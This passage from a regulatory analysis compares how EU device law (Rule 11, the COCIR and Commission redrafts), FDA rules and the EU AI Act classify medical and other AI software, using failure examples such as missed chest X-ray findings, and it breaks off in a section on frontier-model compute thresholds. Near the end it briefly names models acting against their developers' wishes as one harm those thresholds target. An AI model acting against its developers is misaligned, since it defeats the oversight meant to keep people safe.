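Other points in Rule 3 depend only on the purpose of the test. Point (h) puts all tests for cancer screening, diagnosis or staging in class C. MDCG applies it to software that sorts cervical smears into "normal" and "suspicious". The obvious danger is a wrong "normal", but the assessor does not have to show how it would lead to harm, because the legislators had already decided that cancer tests were serious enough for class C. The maker therefore has little room to dispute the class.

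Software that sorts chest X-rays does much the same job, but it comes under Rule 11 because an X-ray is not a sample from the body. Its maker can argue about how serious the patients' condition is and how much the output contributes to the decision. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, the European Commission has proposed no changes to the classification rules for laboratory tests.

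### The Commission's redraft

The law firm Gleiss Lutz says that the current Rule 11 leaves virtually no medical device software in class I. Most developers therefore have to pay a notified body, which many consider out of proportion to the risk. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026) describes certification as overly complex, slow and expensive, particularly for software and for devices that hospitals develop themselves.

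The Commission proposed a new version in December 2025. An official told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that it aimed to match the class more closely to clinical risk and avoid putting software in too high a class. The redraft starts in class I and then lists exceptions:

| Class | The software's output is intended for a disease or condition |
|---|---|
| III | in a critical situation with a risk of causing death or irreversible deterioration |
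| IIb | in a serious situation with a risk of causing serious deterioration or surgery, or to drive clinical management in a critical situation |
| IIa | in a non-serious situation, in a serious one if the output drives clinical management, or in a critical or serious one if it only informs |

Lawyers disagree about whether this would put more software in class I. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) says it would, and that makers of class I software would no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal predicts that almost all medical device software will stay in class IIa or above. The wording supports that prediction, because any situation is critical, serious or non-serious, and the exceptions cover all three. Nothing seems to be left for class I. The Commission presumably did not intend this, and legislators could still correct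 it.

The most detailed criticism is in COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026). COCIR is the trade association for the medical imaging, radiotherapy, health IT and electromedical industries, so its members have a direct interest in lower classes. The paper also finds that no software would fall into class I under the redraft. It adds that the exceptions overlap, and a device that meets several takes the highest class. For example, software that only informs a doctor in a critical situation is listed under class IIa but might also meet the description for class III.

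COCIR's main complaint is about the words "inform" and "drive". The maker writes the intended purpose, so it can describe its product as informing rather than driving clinical management, and may get a lower class without changing the software. COCIR says this choice would decide whether a product stays in class I, which is inconsistent with its own finding that class I is empty. Under the draft text, the choice matters only in critical situations, where it moves a product between classes IIb and IIa. The objection is still sound, because a maker should not be able to lower a product's class by rewording its description.

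COCIR also finds the phrase "risk of causing" too open, because the risk could come from the software's output, the disease, the situation or the way people use the software. Which source counts could decide the class of software that fails silently, for example by missing a lung cancer that then kills the patient. If the risk has to come from the output, the maker could argue that its software did not cause the death. Counting risk from the disease, however, might put any software for a deadly disease in class III, even if its errors were harmless.

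MDCG's reading of the current rule avoids this problem because it refers to decisions based on incorrect information. The redraft does not mention incorrect information, and MDCG would have to write new guidance for the redraft. Legislators could resolve this by stating that the risk includes harm from a wrong, late or missing output.

The European Commission estimates that its whole package of changes to the device rules would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered the changes targeted simplifications with no viable alternatives. The package would also replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews and reduce notified bodies' work on class IIa and IIb devices.

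Under other changes, authorities could review devices already on sale that they believe are in the wrong class, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Manufacturers could also challenge a class decided by a notified body.

### COCIR's alternative

COCIR would drop "inform" and "drive" and set the class by the patient's situation and whether a health professional oversees the software's output.

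| | Critical | Serious | Non-serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without professional oversight | III | IIb | I |
| With professional oversight | IIa | IIa | I |

One advantage of the proposal is that an assessor can check whether a doctor reviews each output, and can reject it, before anyone acts on it. This is easier than deciding whether a sentence in the manual describes informing or driving. The proposal is also stricter about software for patients. A phone app that lets the public check photographs for melanoma would be in class III, but the same app would be in class IIa if a doctor oversaw its use.

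COCIR takes too broad a view of oversight. A doctor who accepts or rejects every dose the software calculates is "in the loop". COCIR also gives credit for a doctor "on the loop", who does not confirm each output but monitors safety and performance over time, for example on a dashboard that shows performance drift. In the same paper, COCIR says that oversight must be real and effective, not merely nominal or retrospective, but a doctor who reviews last month's figures is too late to help a patient whom the software wrongly cleared that month.

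A dashboard may not show the problem even afterwards. In the earlier example of 100,000 chest X-rays, a program with 99% sensitivity passed 59,410 films and missed 10 critical findings. With 50% sensitivity, it passed 59,900 films and missed 500. The share of films passed rises only from 59.4% to 59.9%, so a radiologist watching that figure could easily mistake the change for ordinary variation, even though the software was missing 50 times as many critical findings. To detect the change, someone would have to reread a sample of passed films or trace what happened to the patients.

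COCIR says its approach follows N81, which it describes as giving more weight to control and oversight than the 2014 framework did. But COCIR's argument for using oversight as a criterion is that it reflects residual risk, and IMDRF advises in N81 against basing the category on residual risk. N81 still gives COCIR's proposal some support, because IMDRF allows the intended use to describe how people work with the output, but it does not support a lower class for an untested safeguard.

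The proposed reduction in class for oversight is also large. In a critical situation, software overseen by professionals would drop two classes, from III to IIa, with no requirement to show that the professionals catch its errors. In the experiments on X-rays and mammograms, readers missed many more cancers when the software had wrongly called the film normal. The rule would be better if it lowered the class only after a test showed that professionals catch errors planted in the software's output.

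COCIR's proposed text also seems to have a gap. It puts software used with oversight in class IIa if the risk in a serious situation is a surgical intervention, but the clause on software used without oversight does not mention surgery. If surgery were the only risk, software without oversight could fall back to class I, below the same software with oversight. This is probably a drafting error, and an assessor could often avoid this result by treating needless surgery as a serious deterioration in health.

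As a second option, COCIR suggests abolishing class III for independent software, meaning software that does not control or influence a hardware device. Software for critical and serious situations would then be in class IIb, or in class IIa if there is oversight. COCIR found only three class III software products in EUDAMED, the EU's device database, all for programming implanted nerve stimulators. COCIR argues that software harms people only indirectly, and that hardware for diagnosing melanoma or stroke would reach only class IIb.

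The three entries are weak evidence that independent software is never dangerous enough for class III. The EU has been introducing EUDAMED in stages, so the database may be incomplete. A maker that expects class III can also reword its product's intended purpose or stay out of the market. The argument about indirect harm would also support a lower class for any system whose dangerous error is an omission.

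COCIR's better argument is that clinical investigations, which class III devices normally require, are a poor fit for diagnostic software. Existing images can provide stronger evidence, at least for measuring misses, because researchers can choose ones from patients whose later diagnoses are known and include enough cases of rare conditions. Legislators could keep such software in class III and change the evidence requirement.

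### Doctors' views and the state of the legislation

The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, largely accepts the Commission's classes. CPME's *Proposed amendments to the Commission’s Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026) would add two provisions to Rule 11. One would treat updates to standalone software as low risk and require no new assessment by a notified body if the updates do not materially change the risk to patients. The other would state that the medical professional remains ultimately responsible for clinical decisions.

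The exemption for updates could save a lot of work on minor fixes, but a small change can greatly affect a system that passes cases. In the Danish study of chest X-rays led by Louis Plesner, moving one threshold roughly doubled the share of normal films the software could pass and multiplied the misses by twenty. A maker that alone decides whether an update materially changes the risk could treat such a change as minor.

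The provision on responsibility makes sense when a doctor reviews the output, but it is harder to apply to a normal report that the software wrote by itself. The doctor who ordered the X-ray would be responsible for relying on a reading that no radiologist made, perhaps without knowing it. CPME also opposes relaxing the evidence requirements for high-risk devices and wants the AI Act's current requirements, including human oversight, to keep applying to medical devices.

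National governments generally support the proposal's aims, but in June 2026 the Council of the EU reported that several delegations had found gaps and were cautious about the combined effect of some of the simplifications. On 25 November 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that Parliament was due to vote in December. Parliament's public health committee has now approved its version, which largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

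The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned that the committee's version could create new risks for patients by reducing independent checks. The association also has a financial interest, since its industry earns money from such checks. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, and the current Rule 11 applies until a new law takes effect.

### Device types in the United States

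The FDA defines generic device types in separate regulations and assigns each type a class, rather than covering all medical software with one rule like the EU's Rule 11. A maker looks for a type that matches its product's intended use and technology. If none matches, the device is automatically in class III, but the maker can ask the FDA to create a new type in class I or II through De Novo classification.

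Under 21 CFR 892.2080, triage software that helps radiologists decide which images to read first is in class II. It analyses the images and notifies clinicians about those that may be urgent. It must not remove cases from the reading queue, and it must run alongside the standard of care, which remains the default for every case, so a radiologist still reads the images that the software does not flag.

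This condition deals with the most dangerous error by restricting what the software may do. If triage software misses a collapsed lung, the patient loses the benefit of an early warning, but the film stays in the queue. ChestLink does not meet the condition because it removes films it classifies as normal from the queue.

A patient whose urgent film the software misses can still be harmed by a longer wait. Suppose the software fails to flag a collapsed lung on the fifth film in the queue. A radiologist who reads ten films an hour would normally finish that film within half an hour. If the software moves 20 later films ahead of it, the wait rises to two and a half hours. The regulation requires makers to show that triage is effective, and it gives faster review of the prioritised images as an example. An assessor should also ask for the waiting times of urgent films that the software did not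 flag.

The condition also assumes that radiologists read unflagged films as carefully as before. If they take a missing flag as a sign that a film is normal, the software influences their reading even though its maker does not intend it to. Automation bias makes this plausible. A hospital could check by comparing how often radiologists miss findings on unflagged films before and after it installs the software.

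### Documentation levels and decision support

The FDA considers failures more directly when it sets the amount of software documentation for a premarket submission. Its June 2023 guidance has two levels, basic and enhanced. A maker should provide the enhanced level if a failure or flaw in the software could present a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. The maker should judge this before considering any risk controls and include hazards from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

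This is close to classifying software by its worst foreseeable error, and a promise that a doctor will review the output does not lower the level. But the level determines only what the maker has to document, as the software safety classes in IEC 62304 do. It does not change the device's legal class or extend FDA device regulation to products that the agency does not already regulate as devices.

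US law also excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently rather than rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so ChestLink and similar products remain devices regardless of what their makers write about a doctor's role.

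The severity of a possible error is not one of the conditions for this exclusion. Software that helps a doctor choose between treatments for a fatal disease can qualify if the doctor can check the basis for its recommendations. The FDA can bring such software back under device law if the agency finds that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

Being able to review a recommendation is also less useful when the dangerous error is a missed warning. When a program that reads hospital records warns of sepsis, a doctor can check the temperature and blood results behind the warning, but if the program fails to warn, the doctor has no recommendation to review and may not think of sepsis.

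The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. Under one change, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that offers a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. Law firms disagree about what the revision changed for time-critical decisions. The condition in the law itself still applies, so a maker should be able to show that a professional has enough time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation.

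### The class of software that clears chest X-rays

The table applies these rules to software like ChestLink.

| Rules | Likely class | What the class depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Current Rule 11 | IIb or III | Whether a wrong "normal" is reasonably likely to lead to death or irreversible harm |
| Commission's redraft | IIb or III, but possibly IIa | Whether the situation is critical, and whether the maker can claim that the report only informs |
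| COCIR's main proposal | IIa with oversight, IIb or III without | Whether monitoring on a dashboard counts as oversight |
| COCIR's version without class III | IIa with oversight, IIb without | The same |
| United States | III unless the FDA creates a lower-class type | Whether the software removes films from the radiologists' queue |

Oxipit announced in 2022 that ChestLink had received a class IIb CE mark, which it needed for sale in the EU. That class matches the grid if the software diagnoses patients in a serious but not critical situation. The certificate shows that a notified body accepted the class, but another might have disagreed.

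The text of Rule 11 gives good grounds for class III. Suppose the software reports a film as normal when it shows an early lung cancer. The doctor trusts the report and orders no further tests, and the cancer spreads before anyone finds it. Each of these steps is ordinary, and the harm is irreversible. Some of the findings the software missed in Plesner's study were critical, so errors this severe are more than hypothetical.

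The maker could reply that most patients whose X-rays are wrongly reported as normal would avoid such harm, because many missed findings are minor and patients whose symptoms persist often return. It could also limit the intended use to routine outpatient X-rays, where collapsed lungs and other emergencies are less common. That limit would justify a lower class only if hospitals actually keep emergency X-rays away from the software. It would do little to reduce the harm from missed cancers, since outpatients may have nobody monitoring them after a normal report.

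The software would get some outside review under any of the European versions, but the depth would differ considerably. In class IIa, the notified body might sample another product from the same category and never examine this one's documentation in detail. Class III would normally require a full examination and a clinical investigation.

A maker can also change the class by changing the product. If the software only moved suspicious films to the front of the queue and a radiologist still read the rest, it could qualify as class II triage software in the United States. It would save radiologists much less work, but wrongly marking a film normal would no longer leave it unread.

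## Classing a system under the EU AI Act

Classing a system under the EU AI Act mostly means deciding whether it is high-risk. The Act bans a few practices and sets some transparency duties for systems such as chatbots, but only high-risk systems must meet its demanding requirements, which include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. The provider of a high-risk system must also complete a conformity assessment before sale.

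Article 6 sets out two routes by which a system can be classed as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if its intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or prioritising emergency calls. On the product route, a component can be high-risk because its failure would be dangerous, even if its provider never meant it to protect anyone. The Annex III route depends on intended purpose, so a system whose silent failure could kill somebody may not be classed as high-risk because its use is not on the list.

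The rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the European Commission, high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

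Much of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. The Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page lists them as awaiting formal adoption, with comments open until 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* finds no formal timetable. An assessor should check for a final text before relying on the draft's examples, especially since a July amendment to the Act has already made parts of the draft out of date.

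### When a dangerous failure outweighs the purpose

Under Article 3(14) of the Act, a component is a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers people or property.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended this definition. The legislators thought the old wording was unclear and could put too many systems in the high-risk class. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

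They also added two paragraphs to Article 6. Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. But Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.

In this part of the Act, the worst foreseeable error takes priority over the intended use. For example, Article 6(1b) makes software that decides when a lift's doors close a safety component, because a child gets hurt if the software fails to detect their arm between the doors. This applies even if the maker describes the software's purpose as moving people quickly, which sounds like service efficiency under Article 6(1a).

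The new paragraphs leave a gap where a failure would damage only property. Suppose software tunes a boiler for efficiency, and its failure could crack the boiler and flood an empty basement. The software fits the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14), which covers property, but Article 6(1a) appears to exclude it, and Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. The Commission's draft, written before the amendment, counts danger to property throughout. A court might close the gap by deciding that such software does not serve "solely" non-safety purposes.

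### What counts as a failure

In its draft on regulated products, the European Commission contrasts the two halves of the definition in a table, which in shortened form reads:

| | Safety function | Failure or malfunctioning |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | "Intent based" | "Consequences and risk based" |
| What the assessor looks at | What the provider means the component to do | What happens if the component fails |
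| Provider's control over the answer | High | Lower |
| Main evidence | Instructions, technical documentation and advertising | System architecture, failure modes and their effects |

The columns correspond closely to intended use and worst foreseeable error. The last row means that an assessor who has only the manual and the sales brochure can answer just the left-hand column, and needs a hazard analysis to answer the right-hand one.

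The draft's list of failures covers systems whose dangerous error is failing to give a warning. It includes false negatives, loss of availability, timing errors and drift in performance. Endangerment includes causing a product to remain in an unsafe state or preventing a protective response, so a maker cannot argue that its detector merely failed to help. Purely financial loss, damage to reputation and inconvenience do not count.

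The Commission also limits far-fetched scenarios by saying that the likelihood of failure "must not just be a theoretical possibility". It gives no figure and doesn't specify whether the failure or the resulting harm has to be realistic. If only the failure has to be realistic, the limit excludes almost no machine-learning system. The limit is more useful if it means that the steps following the error must be ones that ordinarily happen with that product.

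The draft's best example is software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a software failure could cause carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire, even though saving energy is not a safety function. Software that only learns the hours a family is at home and schedules the heating around them is not a safety component if its failure would cause nothing worse than discomfort or a higher bill.

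The Commission treats smart thermostats in the same way and concludes that most fall outside the definition. It allows exceptions where a failure could cause more than discomfort, and a footnote mentions foreseeable conditions of use, particularly with children and vulnerable users. A thermostat that leaves the heating off in January without alerting anyone is a nuisance to a healthy couple, but it could kill a frail 85-year-old who lives alone and does not notice the cold. Thermostat makers know that some old people live alone, so an assessor should find it hard to dismiss this case as theoretical.

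### The need for a third-party assessment

Even a component whose failure could kill is high-risk on the product route only if the product itself must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. EU law requires an outside body to examine household gas appliances, so the combustion software meets this condition. The thermostat probably does not, because it usually comes under the rules for radio equipment, which, as the Commission notes, let manufacturers assess the safety of their products themselves. The amendment also added Article 6(1c), under which outside assessments required solely for other risks, such as radio interference, do not count. The thermostat that endangers the 85-year-old would then be a safety component but not high-risk.

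Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it applies official technical standards in full. The Commission says that this choice does not change the AI system's class, because the law has still marked the product for closer scrutiny. A toy maker, for example, cannot take its AI safety component out of the high-risk class by choosing self-assessment.

This condition makes the AI Act status of medical software depend on device law. Software that is itself a device is a regulated product, so it doesn't matter whether it is also a safety component. Its status depends on whether its device class requires a notified body. The table applies this test to software discussed under the device rules, assuming that each program uses AI.

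| Software | Status under device law | Status on the AI Act's product route |
|---|---|---|
| Mole diary with no medical purpose | Not a device | Not high-risk |
| Fertility app for couples trying to conceive | Class I | Not high-risk |
| Fertility app for contraception | Class IIb | High-risk |
| ChestLink | Class IIb | High-risk |
| Software that sorts cervical smears | Class C | High-risk |

Class I devices with a measuring function are harder to place, because a notified body checks only that feature.

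This arrangement saves regulators from judging the same risk twice, but a mistake under the device rules also carries over to the AI Act. If a maker words its purpose so that its software is not a device, neither the notified body's review nor the AI Act's requirements apply. The failure test in Article 3(14) cannot correct this for the mole diary, because it applies to components of products that the listed laws already regulate, and a standalone diary app is not one of those components.

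Changes to device law would therefore also change a system's status under the AI Act. Under COCIR's main proposal for Rule 11, software for non-serious situations would move to class I and so no longer be high-risk under the product route. The Commission's own redraft seems to leave no software in class I, so its new class descriptions would take little software out of the high-risk class.

More importantly, the Commission's proposed device reform would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly only to products in Section A. ChestLink would still be classed as high-risk, but most of the requirements would apply to it only if the Commission wrote equivalent ones into device law.

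The July amendment already does this for machinery. A camera that stops an industrial robot when someone enters its cell remains a safety component, but its requirements will come through the machinery rules, where the Commission must add them in time to apply by 2 August 2028. For Section A products, the amendment also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where sector laws already provide at least equal protection, so that it can limit the matching AI Act requirements.

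### Why the intended purpose decides for listed uses

Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. In its draft on these uses, the European Commission treats a system's intended purpose as the only thing that determines whether the list covers it. The provider must class the system before selling it, so the system does not have to be in use yet.

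Legislators considered the harm from errors when they chose which uses to list, and the Commission must consider it when adding a use. The provider then only has to compare the system's intended purpose with a closed list. This is quicker and more predictable than a hazard analysis, and it works for harms that engineers find hard to grade, such as wrongly losing a place at university. Its weakness is that a dangerous use remains outside the class until someone adds it to the list, which the Commission reviews every year.

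The Commission also rejects, in principle, treating human oversight as a reason not to class a system as high-risk. Oversight does not change what a system is for, so it does not affect whether the system falls within Annex III. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, and it would make little sense if meeting that requirement removed a system from the class.

A provider also cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules. If the modules' joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the Commission assesses them as one system, and this includes AI agents that work together. For example, if a provider sold one module that discards incomplete applications and another that ranks the rest, the first would count as part of the ranking system, even if it could have avoided high-risk status on its own.

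Most providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without outside review. The amendment's recitals indicate that biometric systems are currently the only listed systems for which the Act provides notified bodies. A class IIa medical device and an AI system that decides on unemployment benefits are both high-risk, but only the device must be assessed by an outside body.

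### The four exemptions and tools that drop cases

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system whose purpose is on the list if the system only performs one of four kinds of task. The table gives examples from the Commission's draft.

| Exempt task | Example | What would end the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A narrow procedural task | Sorting visa documents into fixed folders | Scoring documents, hiding them or calling them less useful |
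| (b) Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Producing a substantially different solution |
| (c) Detecting patterns in earlier decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with past ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| (d) Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending or evaluating the outcome of the claim |

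The Act sets no further test of how much harm the system could do. But the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly, and in light of the rule that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. A system that profiles people can never be exempt. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of someone, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

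Suppose a city receives 10,000 applications for social housing, and software removes 3,000 that look ineligible before staff begin. Nobody will read those 3,000, so the software has decided them. It therefore materially influences the outcome and does not qualify for the exemption for preparatory tasks, even though it runs before any human makes a decision. For visa files, the Commission explicitly refuses the exemption to tools that filter out or hide documents. The housing software might qualify if it only sorted all 10,000 applications by district and left every one in the queue.

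The harder cases involve tools that leave something out by mistake. The Commission lets exempt software mark exact duplicates. If that software wrongly marks a second medical certificate as a copy of the first, a case handler may never open it. The exemption depends on the intended task, so an occasional mistake does not remove it. An assessor should check whether the marked document stays visible in the file, where someone can still find it. If the software moves it to an archive, the tool is hiding documents in practice.

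Tools that check finished work raise less concern. If quality-control software misses a bad benefits decision, the applicant is no worse off than without the software, as long as officials do not become less careful because they expect it to catch their mistakes.

The examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page are more lenient than the principles. A system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits can be exempt, because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But a summary saves time only if the official reads less of the originals. If the summary omits a diagnosis, an official who relies on it may refuse a patient treatment they were entitled to.

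Another exempt system shows rescue commanders where casualties are and facts such as their body temperature. The Commission's reason for exempting it is that it presents facts without ranking anyone. Its worst error is to leave a casualty off the map, because a commander has no reason to send help to a place that looks empty. A tool that interprets wildfire data to prepare decisions on where to station firefighters is also exempt, partly because analysts and the commander will evaluate and confirm the priorities.

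The classification in these examples depends largely on the expected human check, although the Commission says elsewhere that a provider cannot lower the class simply by requiring human involvement. The examples give credit for human oversight without requiring a test of whether it works. A provider could test it by removing a diagnosis from some summaries and counting how many officials find it in the original report.

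The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can request the assessment. The July amendment kept these duties but reduced the information that providers must register. A useful assessment would list what the tool can remove, omit or mark as finished, and who would notice.

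### Three systems with dangerous silences

The Swedish ambulance tool is the easiest to classify. Annex III point 5(d) covers systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities in dispatching emergency services. The tool ranks waiting patients, so it is high-risk, even if a dispatcher makes the final decision. None of the exemptions applies, because the tool scores individual cases and very likely profiles patients by predicting their health from personal data.

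How the maker describes the tool still affects who checks it. If the tool is also a medical device in class IIa or above, the amended Article 43 requires it to go through the device procedure, which involves a notified body. If the maker presents it as logistics software that performs no clinical assessment, it may avoid device law. It would still be high-risk under Annex III, but the maker would assess its own conformity. A wrongly low score would put a patient with early sepsis in the same danger in both cases. The logistics description would be hard to defend, however, because the tool predicts what the ambulance crew will find.

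Small differences in function can take an emergency-call tool out of the high-risk class. According to the Commission's examples, software that listens to a call and helps the call-taker judge its severity is high-risk. Software that transcribes unclear calls and picks out relevant keywords is not, because it does not evaluate or classify the call. The Commission says this software saves the call-taker from asking the caller to repeat things. Suppose a caller says that her husband is not breathing and the software drops the word "not" from its transcript. The call-taker might not ask her to repeat it, because the software is meant to make that unnecessary, and the error would be as dangerous as a wrong severity rating.

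The code-review tool reads changes that programmers propose and approves those it classifies as safe. Its worst error is approving a faulty change to, say, an infusion pump's software, which could cause the pump to give a patient a fatal dose. Annex III does not list code review. On the product route, a safety component must be part of the product or intended to be, and this tool stays with the developer. It is therefore probably not high-risk. Device law still makes the pump's manufacturer responsible for the pump's safety, but it does not classify the review tool.

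The answer changes if the maker builds the checker into the pump, where it decides whether to install each update. The checker is then a component whose failure endangers patients, and it is high-risk if a notified body must assess the pump.

Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft limits this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity and excludes those intended only for cybersecurity. A tool that reviews a water utility's code for security flaws would therefore not be covered, even if a flaw it missed let an attacker cut off the water. The Commission notes that the cybersecurity exclusion applies only to critical infrastructure. A security component inside a regulated product can still qualify as a safety component if its failure endangers people.

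The same tool could become high-risk for an unrelated reason. If an employer also uses it to rate programmers' performance, as the provider intends, it falls under the Annex III rules on employment. The high-risk rules would then protect programmers from unfair ratings, but the tool's approval of unsafe code would still not affect its classification.

The third system is a moderation filter that scans messages on a social network and sends worrying ones to human moderators. Its worst error is passing a message in which someone says they are about to take their own life. Annex III does not list content moderation, and the filter is not a regulated product, so it is probably not high-risk. Yet in one of the Commission's examples, a crisis chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to emergency mental health services is high-risk, partly because it "carries a risk of misclassification". A provider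 could use the same language model in both systems, and the model could miss the same message in each.

The difference is partly justified because people who write to a crisis service expect a quick response, whereas people who post on a social network may not expect anyone to be watching. But a network that advertises its filter as a way to find users at risk creates a similar expectation, and those users' friends may leave it to the moderators to respond. Claiming that the filter assesses a person's suicide risk may also give it a medical purpose and bring it under medical device law.

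A filter on a very large platform still faces some scrutiny if it falls outside the high-risk class. Such platforms have separate EU duties to assess and reduce risks and undergo audits, which the amendment's recitals describe as the first point of entry for assessing AI embedded in the platform. A smaller forum for teenagers with eating disorders has no such audit, although a missed message there may be more likely.

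### A ban that depends on foreseeable outcomes

The July amendment bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It takes a third approach, which relies on neither the provider's purpose alone nor the severity of an error alone.

Under the new Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the rule if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the rule if two other conditions hold together:

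- The system's design, training or capabilities make such output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the output reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Under the ban, the provider has to take reasonably foreseeable misuse into account, including attempts to get round the safeguards. A provider of a general image generator therefore cannot rely on terms of service that forbid these images. For users, the ban depends on purpose, so someone who produces such an image by accident does not break it. High-risk classification, by contrast, depends on the system's intended purpose, which by definition excludes reasonably foreseeable misuse.

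The word "reproducible" makes the rule testable, because an inspector can repeat the same requests and see whether the system keeps producing the banned output, without having to prove what the company intended. A single result that nobody can repeat would probably not be enough.

A similar test could work for some silent failures. Suppose an inspector gives the moderation filter 200 messages that describe suicidal plans in indirect language, and it misses the same 60 every time. That is a reproducible weakness, and the provider would have to show that something else reliably catches those messages. The test would work less well for intermittent failures, such as a crash that stops the filter for an hour.

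The test also creates a problem if regulators use it to assign a class, because they would count a system's safeguards before deciding whether the rule applies. That makes sense for a ban, which would otherwise prohibit nearly every capable image generator, but IMDRF advises against it for risk categories. The duty to correct reported misuse also helps less when a filter wrongly passes a message, because nobody reports a message that no moderator saw, whereas the victim of a fake image can find it and complain.

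### Classing scenarios instead of fields of use

The boundaries were hard to apply even before the Act became law. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, classified 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft Act. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not clearly place the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in its sample could have been from 18% to 58%. Much of the uncertainty came from critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

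That survey is now mainly of historical interest, because legislators have since added the exemptions in Article 6(3) and rewritten the definition of a safety component. Some of its unclear cases would be easier to classify today, but others would probably still depend on a fine distinction, as with the keyword tool for emergency calls.

In the same year, *Taking AI Risks Seriously*, by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, argued that broad fields of application give a poor estimate of risk, particularly for general-purpose AI, and that regulators should instead apply the Act's categories to specific risk scenarios. Its model, which borrows from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, estimates risk from four interacting factors: the hazard, who or what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how people respond.

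Annex III leaves a forum's moderation filter off the high-risk list whether the forum serves stamp collectors or teenagers with eating disorders. The filter could miss a suicidal message on either forum, but such messages are rare on the first and far more common on the second, where users are also more vulnerable and there may be no moderator awake at 3 a.m. A classification based on scenarios could put the filter in the high-risk group when it is used on the teenagers' forum.

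Classifying by worst foreseeable error would also cover the code-review tool. The tool is plainly more dangerous when it approves changes to an infusion pump than when it approves changes to a restaurant's website, and the assessor would not have to ask whether the tool is part of the pump.

This approach could understate the risk of the ambulance tool. Its maker could describe a service in which nurses phone every waiting patient every 15 minutes. Counting those calls would make the risk look moderate, and the tool might leave the high-risk class. But the nurses are least likely to have time for the calls on the busiest nights, when the tool matters most. The factor for response would bring credit for oversight back into the classification, and it would need the same testing.

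The number of scenarios also grows quickly. A provider selling the filter to 500 forums cannot know all their users, and one product could end up with many classes. The choice of scenarios would matter as much as the wording of an intended-use statement, and the provider would probably decide both. Two assessors might agree on every step of a scenario but disagree about whether it is typical enough to set the class.

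These problems are smaller if the Commission uses scenarios when it reviews Annex III. It could examine moderation filters in several settings, consult crisis services, and then add to the annex those filters intended for services aimed at vulnerable people. Providers would still have a short list to check before sale, and it would reflect what happens when a filter misses a message. For an unlisted system, an assessor can use the same scenarios to show a buyer why the lack of high-risk status is weak evidence of how dangerous a silent failure would be.

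## Classing frontier models by what they could do at worst

The intended use of a frontier model is roughly whatever its users ask for, apart from a list of forbidden uses. The same model may draft a wedding speech, review the code for an infusion pump and answer a question about chest pain. Nobody can tell from the label "general-purpose assistant" who might get hurt or how badly, so legislators and developers class these models first by how much computation went into training them, and then by whether they have particular dangerous abilities.

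Neither method relies on the provider's account of what the model is for, so both resemble classification by worst foreseeable error. But they mostly cover harms from weapons, cyberattacks and models that act against their developers' wishes, which means a model that tells thousands of people having strokes to go to sleep instead of getting help could fall below every threshold.

### Training compute as a first screen

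Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets its line at 10^26. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

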